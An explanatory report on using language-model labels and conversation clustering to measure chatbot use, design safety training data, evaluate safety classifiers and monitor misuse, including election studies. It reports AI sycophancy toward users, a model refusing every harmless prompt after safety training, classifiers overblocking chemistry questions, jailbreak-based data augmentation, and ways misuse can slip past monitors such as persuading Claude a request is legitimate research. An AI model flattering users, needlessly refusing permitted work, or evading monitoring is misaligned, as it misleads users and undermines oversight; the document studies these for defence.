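Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even with only the seven best models, it was possible to get a false difference in about 70% of cases. A reader who sees only the final combination cannot tell whether someone chose it for its result.

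Highly accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions if their errors are more common in one group than another. On one task, some labels had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Suppose a model's false-alarm rate for legal requests is 1% in English and 2% in Portuguese. The share of requests for legal help will then appear about one percentage point higher in Brazil than in Britain, even if the true shares are equal. With 100,000 conversations from each country, the difference will also be highly statistically significant, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

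The 31% is not a forecast for a study of chatbot use today, because it could overstate or understate the risk. It may be too high because the best models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, and risk fell as models improved. Many of the datasets were also small, so some of the human results treated as the truth were close calls, and errors were most common near the threshold for significance. The figure may be too low because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which are presumably the ones models find hardest. There is still little reason to expect the problem to have gone away.

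More recent models still differ a good deal. In one area of Pinterest's policy, Dobi and colleagues compared models with a single human reviewer, using expert labels as the standard. Compared with the human, the share of violations found was 14 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 points lower for GPT-5.4, and 4 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini's false-alarm rate was 6 points higher than the other two models'. A company that switched models could easily mistake a gap of that size for a change in users' behaviour.

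A small number of human labels helped more than Baumann and colleagues expected. With only 100 human labels, false differences appeared about 10% of the time. Adding as many as 100,000 uncorrected model labels raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections reduced false differences again, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points in some cases. Which error is worse for a company depends on how it uses the results, since publishing a false difference between countries is embarrassing but missing a rise in fraud may be costly.

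Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, yet a few paraphrases were enough to flip many individual results. Both can be true because rewording a prompt can change which texts the model gets wrong without changing how many. Writing a prompt carefully therefore doesn't replace trying several prompts and reporting all the results.

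### A minimum procedure

The following test would take two people about a week for one category, allowing a minute per conversation and time to settle disagreements. If a company doesn't let its analysts read conversations, authorised staff would have to do the reading. Privacy rules need not prevent this, since Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations for the 2024 checks.

1. Write down the category's definition, with an option for "none of these", before running the model. Two people then label the same 200 conversations separately. If kappa is below about 0.6, they should revise the definition and label a new set, since the model cannot be more consistent than the rule it applies. The cut-off is a convention, and the reasons for the disagreements matter more than the number.

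2. Draw 1,000 conversations at random from the data that the study will describe. One person labels them without seeing the model's labels, and reads the summaries only afterwards, noting what they left out. A test on WildChat is useful for finding bad questions early but doesn't replace this step.

3. Publish the full table of human labels against model labels, with the sensitivity, specificity and kappa. Break it down by language or by any other group that the study will compare. If the error rates differ between the groups by as much as the result does, there is no result.

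4. For a category below about 1% of conversations, also check 500 flagged conversations, and a sample of unflagged ones that favours high concern scores and records each one's chance of selection.

5. Correct the estimate and give its margin of error, using prediction-powered inference for common categories and the weighted samples from step 4 for rare ones.

6. Repeat the labelling with at least one model from another company and two rewordings of the prompt, all chosen in advance, and report every result. If the conclusion changes, the human labels from step 2 are the better guide, even though there are only 1,000 of them.

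## Choosing training data and test questions by category

Once the checks confirm the tenant's category is sound, the company can use it to create training examples, for instance to teach the model not to cite the wrong country's law. Staff set a quota of, say, 2,000 examples and divide it among the countries tenants write from. Lawyers or a language model write new requests, so the company doesn't have to train on the tenant's letter. Staff also specify what a good reply does, such as asking where the tenant lives before citing a law. The company adds the examples to the next model's training data, then tests that model on tenancy questions it has not seen.

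Companies have described all of these steps, though usually not for the same category. In a video interview released with Clio in December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues said they looked for clusters with high rates of refusals or safety flags. If the requests in a cluster were clearly harmless, Anthropic hired people to write training data on the topic and also generated synthetic data, so that Claude would refuse less often. It did not train on the conversations in the cluster. These remarks are good evidence that clusters influenced Claude's training data, but they do not show how much Claude's behaviour changed as a result.

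### A documented case: advice about relationships

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026), a later case that includes a retest, Anthropic sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic drew on earlier research to sort these into nine domains, such as health, careers and parenting. A model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with or praise the user.

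Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose relationships for training because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 conversations, or about 4,500. Roughly 1,100 of those were sycophantic, about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

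Choosing categories by their absolute number of sycophantic replies makes sense if every such reply does about the same harm. But flattering someone who wants to stop taking a medicine could do more damage than flattering several people about their text messages. Anthropic plans separate tests for high-stakes questions about health, law, parenting and money.

To find out what made Claude sycophantic, Anthropic measured how often users pushed back against its answers. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the difference between domains. At those rates, Claude would be sycophantic in about 11% of relationship conversations (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%), far below the observed 25%.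 Pushback may have a stronger effect on relationship advice, or the main cause may be something else, such as hearing only one side of a quarrel.

Anthropic built synthetic scenarios around the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another instance graded them against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave.

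The retest used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. The new model had to continue each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Its rate also fell across the other domains, and Anthropic describes this as the training generalising.

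The same pattern would appear if some other change between the two models had reduced sycophancy everywhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new data contributed, because it had no comparison model trained without that data. The test conversations may also favour the newer model, since Anthropic chose ones in which older models had failed.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) has the kind of control that the relationship study lacked. It used Claude Opus 5 to write, rewrite and score two sets of training text with nearly the same procedure. One set was based on Claude's constitution and the other on an invented handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. Comparing models trained on the two sets can separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of extra training on text written this way. For relationship advice, the control could be an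 equal number of scenarios on a neutral subject.

### Setting the quota

A quota that matches usage puts most of the training data into common requests, where it may be needed least. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) instead generated 8,000 examples for each of 16 kinds of refusal to train a classifier that identifies why a model refused. Equal quotas give the classifier enough examples of rare categories, but may also make it predict those categories too often in real use.

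A third option is to set the mix of training data by level of risk. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available safety classifier. Its designers divided its written policies into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories and generated training examples from them. Each policy has one of four risk tiers, which determines the mix of training data and the share of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

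Harmless requests are easy to neglect when choosing training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) reports that one OpenAI model refused every harmless prompt in a test after its first round of training on human rankings. Annotators had ranked possible replies to each prompt, but too few of their rankings for harmless prompts included a low-ranked refusal, so the model learned to favor refusals without learning when they were inappropriate.

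The proportions also matter when every kind of example is present. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found that the model became safer only when it also refused more harmless requests. They also varied the share of requests about self-harm, which call for a sympathetic refusal. The model's style on these was poor when they were about a quarter as common as prompts it should answer. Making the two about equally common improved the style without hurting the other safety results.

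A company that wants its model to refuse to write fraudulent letters to landlords should also commission many training examples in which the model helps with honest ones. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions a deposit.

### How a category selects the rule

OpenAI's 2024 rule-based rewards method used a request's category to determine what kind of reply the model should give. The research version covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It divided each subject into narrower categories, and each category called for a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full help. Some categories marked the boundary of what was allowed. For instance, a request to classify hateful text called for full help because the user was not asking for new hateful text.

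A language model then graded each reply on simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether it refused, whether it apologised and whether it was judgemental. Software combined the grades with a score for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here *p* is the prompt and *c* is the reply. *R*ᵣₘ is the helpfulness score, *φ*ᵢ is usually the grader's estimate of the probability that statement *i* is true, and *w*ᵢ is that statement's weight. Training adjusts the model to produce replies with higher totals.

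In an invented example, a user wants help forging a landlord's signature. Requests in this category should get a brief refusal, and the weights are +3 for refusing, −2 for being judgemental and −4 for complying.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 1.0 | +3 | 4.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.5 | +3 − 2 | 2.5 |
| Instructions for forging the signature | 3.0 | −4 | −1.0 |

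Ranking by helpfulness alone would put the forgery instructions first. In the real system, software chose the weights by comparing four synthetic replies of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues measured how often each model avoided unsafe content and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests. They combined the two percentages into an F1 score, here their harmonic mean. In the human evaluation, the results were:

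| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards did best on F1, which gives equal weight to unsafe replies and needless refusals. That may be fair for rude jokes, but for instructions that could kill people, a company might reasonably prefer the model with no observed unsafe replies, even though it refused about 15% of harmless requests.

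The method also depends on correct labels. If the labelling model classified the tenant's honest letter as criminal advice, training would reward the model being trained for refusing her. Mu and colleagues used automatic labels in their experiments and acknowledge that these sometimes differed from human labels.

OpenAI's next published method, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), taught models the text of the safety rules. The company inserted the rules for a prompt's category into the model's instructions and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. It then removed the rules and trained the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules unaided. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models. *STAR-1* (2025) adapted it using eight safety categories, producing 41,000 instruction-category pairs and attaching the category's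 policy to each.

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the categories but changed what it rewarded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that rewarding refusals makes a model too sensitive to wording. They used two wordings to ask OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

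The newer method bases the reward on the reply:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

The safety score *s* and the helpfulness score *h* both run from 0 to 1. For safety, 0 is a serious violation of the category's policy and 1 is full compliance. A refusal can get partial credit for helpfulness by giving a reason and offering a safe alternative. For example, a complete answer to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1.

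Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the newer method was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. This is better evidence that the method caused the improvement than a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways.

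The change should also make some labelling errors less harmful. If the tenant's letter were labelled as criminal advice, the grader would now check the reply itself against the policy on wrongdoing and should find nothing wrong with it. But a harmful request in the wrong category could still lead to a wrong grade. If someone asked for a stranger's home address and the labelling model filed the request under erotic content, the grader would check the reply against a policy that may not mention addresses, and could give it full marks. Both consequences are inferred from the design, and OpenAI has not reported either as a result.

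### Turning written categories into a classifier

A company can also use categories to train a separate safety classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. The "constitution" in this paper is a list of forbidden kinds of content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and allowed kinds, such as explaining school chemistry. It is different from the document about Claude's behaviour.

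Anthropic's researchers used a model trained to help with requests even when they are harmful. It wrote requests for each category and then replies to them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. Software created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known tricks for evading safety rules (jailbreaks). The researchers added harmless conversations from contractors rather than Anthropic's users, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies.

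The allowed list had three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons, and without examples of other crimes on the allowed list, it might have learned to flag anything that sounded criminal.

Adding synthetic examples from the allowed list improved the classifiers' resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples can make a classifier better at catching harmful requests because staff limit how many false alarms it may raise. If it mistakes school chemistry questions for weapons questions, staff must raise its threshold to stay within the limit, and it then misses more real attempts. Removing any of the three parts of the list made the classifiers worse.

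An early version, aimed at a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use. The improved chemical-weapons version raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Its designers had greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, but they had also changed the thresholds and the amount of training data, so the longer list accounts for only part of the improvement.

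*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the method for producing synthetic data but changed the classifiers. The new system reads each reply together with the request. A first check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that takes more. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, well below the earlier system's 0.38%, but the two systems had different lists of forbidden content. The gain also came largely from the new design, so it is not evidence that the written categories had improved.

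*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that defines each category in its own detailed document. The one on harassment is more than 300 lines long. Each document is the source of the labelling model's prompts, the human annotators' guidelines and the test questions for its category. This keeps all three consistent, but a mistake in the definition will affect the test as well as the labels.

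### Adding the user's purpose

A category usually identifies a request's subject, but whether the request is harmful often depends on the user's intent. An honest tenant and a fraudster might ask for almost identical letters. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) tested whether a safety classifier improves if it also learns to describe the user's intent.

Annotators labelled 1,275 difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset as safe or harmful and described each user's aim in one sentence. The prompts were chosen because a set of classifiers gave them a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Agreement between annotators on the harm labels had a kappa of only 0.55, and their labels differed from the dataset's original ones on 28% of prompts. Some disagreement is unsurprising in such hard cases, but it limits how accurate any classifier trained on them can be.

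The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in two ways. Both versions had to describe the user's intent before labelling the prompt. One earned a reward for giving the correct label in the right format. The other also needed its description to match the annotator's, as judged by another language model. These are their F1 scores on five outside tests:

| Test | Reward for the label only | Reward for the label and intent |
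|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The average rose by 0.018, but scores fell on two of the five tests. The biggest gains were on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Knowing the user's purpose should help most in these cases. By contrast, AEGIS 2.0 covers a broad range of hazards. *AEGIS2.0* describes the dataset behind the test, which has 12 main hazard categories and 30,947 labelled exchanges.

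The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The 95% intervals for the two averages, 0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847, overlap slightly. The intervals probably reflect the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. In another experiment by the same researchers, the best run averaged 0.812, but ten runs on different sets of training pairs averaged 0.795. The model that judged the descriptions of intent was also imperfect. It agreed with an expert on 74% of a sample, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

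The classifier was trained on only 1,275 prompts, yet it did better on average than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which had no extra training and scored 0.815. A company with a few hundred borderline letters to landlords might therefore benefit from having people record each sender's purpose as well as the right label. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts in English, so they do not show whether the gain would carry over to long conversations.

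### How an average hides the worst category

Once training is finished, the company needs to know how often the model still fails. If the test has categories, the overall failure rate is

$$R=\sum_{k}w_k f_k ,$$

where *w*ₖ is category *k*'s share of all requests and *f*ₖ is the share of requests in that category that the model handles badly. Suppose there are three categories:

| Category | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to *R* |
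|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Sensitive | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 20% | 0.020% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.209% |

The model fails on one dangerous request in five, but the overall rate, *R*, is only about 0.21%. If the model failed on every dangerous request, *R* would rise only to 0.29%. If instead the failure rate for sensitive requests rose from 1% to 2%, *R* would rise to 0.31%. A team that tried only to reduce *R* would therefore have little reason to work on the dangerous category.

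*R* correctly estimates how often the model mishandles a randomly chosen request. But at ten million requests a day, the 0.1% that are dangerous amount to 10,000, and the model would mishandle 2,000 of them.

One remedy is to multiply each contribution by a severity score. With scores of 1 for everyday, 10 for sensitive and 100 for dangerous requests, the dangerous category accounts for 65% of the weighted total. Lowering its score to 20 reduces that share to 27%. The result depends heavily on the scores, which have no agreed scale, and a company could make a model look safer by choosing them after the test. The company should choose the scores in advance and also publish the failure rate for each category, so that readers can apply their own scores.

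Severity can also vary within a category. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer training method made the remaining unsafe replies less severe. A simple failure rate cannot show that improvement, because it counts a slightly careless answer the same as detailed instructions for making a weapon.

To report a rate for each category, the tester needs enough questions in every one. Measuring a 20% failure rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 dangerous requests, and a tester who sampled at random would need 250,000 requests to find that many. It is easier to write 250 questions for each category, measure the failure rates separately and weight them by each category's real share of requests to calculate *R*. Even if the model handled all 250 dangerous questions well, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

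Averages hide the same problem in real results. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat prompts that Claude itself had not refused, about nine times the 0.38% for general traffic. They also wrongly flagged 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A chemist would have found the system much more restrictive than one would expect from the average for general traffic.

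OpenAI built a 2024 fairness study on 66 use cases. Dividing a test by use case can reveal unequal treatment that occurs in only one kind of request, such as requests for job references, and would barely change the average across all requests.

### Test questions based on real use

Clusters can also supply the subjects for test questions, as they did for most of the 3,600 tasks in a test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences. According to the model's system card, Anthropic had a language model write the tasks, then filtered them for realism. The tasks based on clusters covered everyday requests such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose what to explore. Mythos Preview repeatedly chose between two tasks, and the researchers used its choices to rank the tasks by Elo score, a rating system also used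 for chess players.

Anthropic ran this test as part of its research on the model's welfare, so it is not evidence about misuse, but the design would suit other tests. The lowest-ranked tasks were mostly requests to harass people, sabotage their property or hack into systems. If Anthropic had used only common clusters, the set would probably have contained few harmful tasks, and Anthropic could have learned little from the ranking about how the model regards them.

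The system card also describes using clusters to test how the model reacts to difficult conversations. Anthropic first used Clio to find when existing Claude models expressed something like distress or frustration. This happened in 1.7% of Claude.ai conversations, and in 97% of those cases the model had failed at a task and the user had criticised it. Smaller clusters included users trying to jailbreak Claude and distressed users who rejected help. Claude Opus 4.6 then played the user in 30 simulated conversations for each cluster.

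The jailbreak cluster made up only about 0.03% of all conversations but got as many simulations as the most common cluster. An equal quota like this suits a search for rare reactions, though 30 conversations is a small sample. If the model reacted badly in 5% of such conversations, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no bad reaction in 30.

Synthetic questions may also differ from real ones in style. Anthropic had several Claude models imitate users' messages in coding sessions, then tested whether the same models could tell the imitations from the originals. More capable models were better at both, but detection improved faster than imitation. Real messages tended to be shorter, with typing errors, long file names and unexplained commands. Similarly, a model writing a test question about deposits might neatly state the country, the dates and the sum in dispute, when a real tenant might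 just paste in her landlord's letter and type "can he do this".

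## Monitoring use and checking safety classifiers

A company tests a model on requests that its staff think of in advance. Once the model is public, staff also have to notice misuse that nobody thought of, some of which is visible only when they compare conversations. For example, a fraudster might use 400 accounts to request nearly the same letter about a stained carpet, each time with a different tenant's name. Each request looks harmless on its own, so a safety classifier that processes one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag it, but clustering groups the requests together.

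### Three published cases

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which clusters led Anthropic to remove accounts. One was the network that asked for search-engine keywords, in which no single conversation broke a rule. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Those conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts because someone was coordinating them. It generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind.

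In the third case, Clio showed a large amount of suspicious traffic from several accounts, and investigators concluded that the account holders were selling access to Claude without permission. A reseller's customers may make ordinary requests, so checking the content of each conversation would probably have found nothing.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, software that searches for repeated text would have missed several of these operations because of the formats they used, but Clio grouped the conversations together.

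When a cluster looks suspicious, a small number of authorised staff at Anthropic read the flagged conversations in a secure environment, investigate the accounts and decide whether to remove them. They need to investigate because innocent events can produce the same pattern. If a housing charity published a template letter, 400 honest tenants might paste it into Claude in the same week, and their cluster would look much like the fraudster's. The tenants' accounts would probably look different, because they would have opened them at different times and used them for other things.

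Three successes show that the method can work, but not how often it does. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent and how many operations the clustering missed.

Misuse can also build up within a single account. A fraudster might ask for a letting agency's letterhead on Monday, a demand for payment on Tuesday and a list of new tenants' likely questions on Wednesday. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, a technique for such cases. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to look for problems with the account as a whole, rather than comparing many accounts on one subject as clustering does. Anthropic uses it to monitor possible cyberattacks and Claude's use of computers, where each step may look harmless.

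### Who can trace a cluster to an account

Clio's safety runs have no aggregation thresholds or auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy tests on Clio's research output therefore don't show how well safety runs protect privacy. These runs also cover some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, which the published statistics leave out. Anthropic excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data.

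A company has good reason to drop both protections. A fraud ring may be too small to pass the threshold, and the auditor would remove a cluster in which several accounts were writing threats to one named person, because the description could identify the victim. The company also needs to know which accounts to remove.

The same system raises a civil-liberties concern because it can find any group its operator asks about. An analyst who can search for fraudulent letters to landlords can change the facet question, which users never see, to search for tenants planning a rent strike or people who criticise a government. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs could interfere with privacy or civil liberties, and that some users may find its mere existence invasive.

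Anthropic's safeguards against this are internal. It restricts access, collects summaries where it doesn't need full conversations, and limits how long it keeps data. In 2024 it said that Clio did not support analysis based on geography, yet its October 2026 election study used a sample drawn only from the United States. A country is a very coarse location, and staff may have selected the sample before running the tool. Still, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has loosened the limit or never applied it to the choice of sample.

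Information about users can also leave the company. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomes Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse and notes that the company shared intelligence with relevant authorities and industry partners when appropriate. Few people would object when the subject is a biological weapon, but for lesser offences users have to rely on the company's judgement of what is appropriate.

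The case for safety runs is strong when staff search for conduct that a published policy already forbids, and weaker when they explore without a stated purpose. Outsiders could better judge whether the access rules work if they regularly saw figures on how many accounts staff traced and acted against, and how many decisions staff reversed on appeal.

### Comparing classifier flags with concern scores

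Clusters can also expose mistakes in the safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they then compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. An invented example shows how to read the comparison:

| Cluster | Average concern score | Share flagged | Likely reading |
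|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes for leftovers | 1.0 | 0.1% | Both find it harmless |
| Letters disputing a deposit | 1.2 | 15% | Possible false alarms |
| Letters demanding invented debts | 4.1 | 10% | Possible misses |
| Programs that steal passwords | 4.7 | 90% | Both find it harmful |

Across the real clusters, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, so a straight line based on one would account for about half of the variation in the other. The measures still disagree on many clusters, and these are the ones worth reading about.

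Several clusters had many flags but low concern scores. Besides the résumés, they included conversations about choosing profile pictures and programming questions related to security or networking. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. These typically list a character's weapons, attacks and the damage each one does, so a classifier might easily mistake them for violent content. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers flagged the résumés because they contain personal details, which also appear when someone is trying to track or target a person.

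In other clusters, the concern scores were high but the classifiers flagged too few conversations. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy covers them. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

Leaving the other 69% of the role-play conversations unflagged was not necessarily a mistake. A cluster's name describes its members only roughly, and a story with a sensitive theme may break no rule. Even if a conversation should have been flagged, Claude may have refused the user's request.

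Matching averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose a cluster contains 100 letters, the classifier flags ten of them, and the labelling model gives ten a high concern score. The averages would look consistent even if the two sets of ten had no letter in common. The comparison is therefore good for finding mistakes a classifier makes consistently about a subject, such as flagging every résumé, but poor for finding scattered mistakes within a subject. It also treats the concern score as the correct answer, even though that score comes from another model and could be wrong.

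Once staff know that résumés trigger false alarms, they can add harmless résumés to the classifier's training data. They can then repeat the comparison on new conversations to check whether the correction worked and whether the classifier has started to miss people who are compiling personal details about a target.

### Watching a new capability

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Tests before the launch had shown that this ability could help people produce and distribute spam, so Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

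Anthropic couldn't anticipate every other risk, so after the launch it had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues say the safety team used the results to understand the harms better, refine its safeguards and act against accounts. Clustering makes sense at this point because a new capability has no history of misuse to base a list of harms on. But their paper describes the results only in general terms, so it's hard to judge how much the clusters added to what the earlier tests had found.

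### The 2024 US election

In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's safety staff used the same approach to look for unforeseen harms in clusters of political conversations. Most of what they found was ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), users asked Claude to explain or analyse political systems, policies, events or data in about two thirds of election-related conversations.

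Some clusters led to further runs and limited human reading, and in some cases Anthropic removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its policy already prohibited this, so a search for unknown harms mainly found a known one. This is mildly reassuring, although a subtle influence operation would have been harder to recognise than ordinary campaign material.

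Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including both warnings and bans. Because the figure counts actions, it can't be used to estimate how many conversations broke the rules.

### The 2026 midterms and their denominators

For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the details: they were a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September. The published percentages are easier to judge as numbers of conversations:

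| Subject | Share of the sample | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Violations of the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

EconoTimes reports that 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for the share of requests about whom to vote for. If so, the sample probably contained fewer than 25 such requests. If the figure for violations is also an upper end, Anthropic may have found only one violation.

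Even if it found exactly five, the true share could, by chance alone, be anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005%. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate, because a model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000 would produce five false violations. The figure supports the claim that such requests were rare in consumer chats, but it can't show whether they became more or less common from week to week.

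Even a tiny share can amount to many conversations. If people in the United States had ten million conversations with Claude in a week, 0.002% of them would be 200. The sample also excluded developers' traffic, and anyone who wanted to generate thousands of misleading messages would probably write a program instead of typing into a chat window.

On Election Day, 3 November, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). More than 5% touched on elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Anthropic reports that misuse remained rare.

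That 5% isn't directly comparable with the figure for 2024, when election-related activity reached just over 1% of use in the weeks before the vote. The 2026 figure covers one day of consumer chats in one country, while the 2024 figure is an average over several weeks and all of Anthropic's products, including developers' software that has nothing to do with elections. Election use may well have grown between the two elections, but these figures can't show by how much.

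The midterm study also found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests for help with comparing the options or reaching a decision were much more common when the contest was a less prominent one, such as a judicial election or a ballot measure. An overall average would hide this difference, which gives staff who want to test Claude for political bias a reason to include less prominent contests in their tests.

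If most users want information, improving the answers may matter more than catching the few who break the rules. Before the vote, Anthropic arranged to supply Claude with voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it from state and local offices. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT with the same nonprofit.

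### Assessing every conversation

Clio usually works on a sample, so it can miss a small operation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses each of its conversations. After Claude replies, the software adds a short instruction to consider whether the conversation is safe. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

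Having Claude label the conversation takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed it, and the servers still hold the results in memory. A separate labelling model would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of those the classifier considered high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two models, so they leave out anything both models overlook. At a 1% rate, ten million conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms, far more than staff could read, so the priority score matters more than the flag.

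The method may also miss a harmful request if the user has persuaded Claude that it is legitimate research, because the same argument is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. A separate classifier with different training might be harder to mislead.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Clustering is still needed, because each of the 400 letters about a stained carpet would look harmless to the model that wrote it, and someone would have to compare them.

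A monitoring method can only cover the conversations it receives. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and record-keeping, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer.

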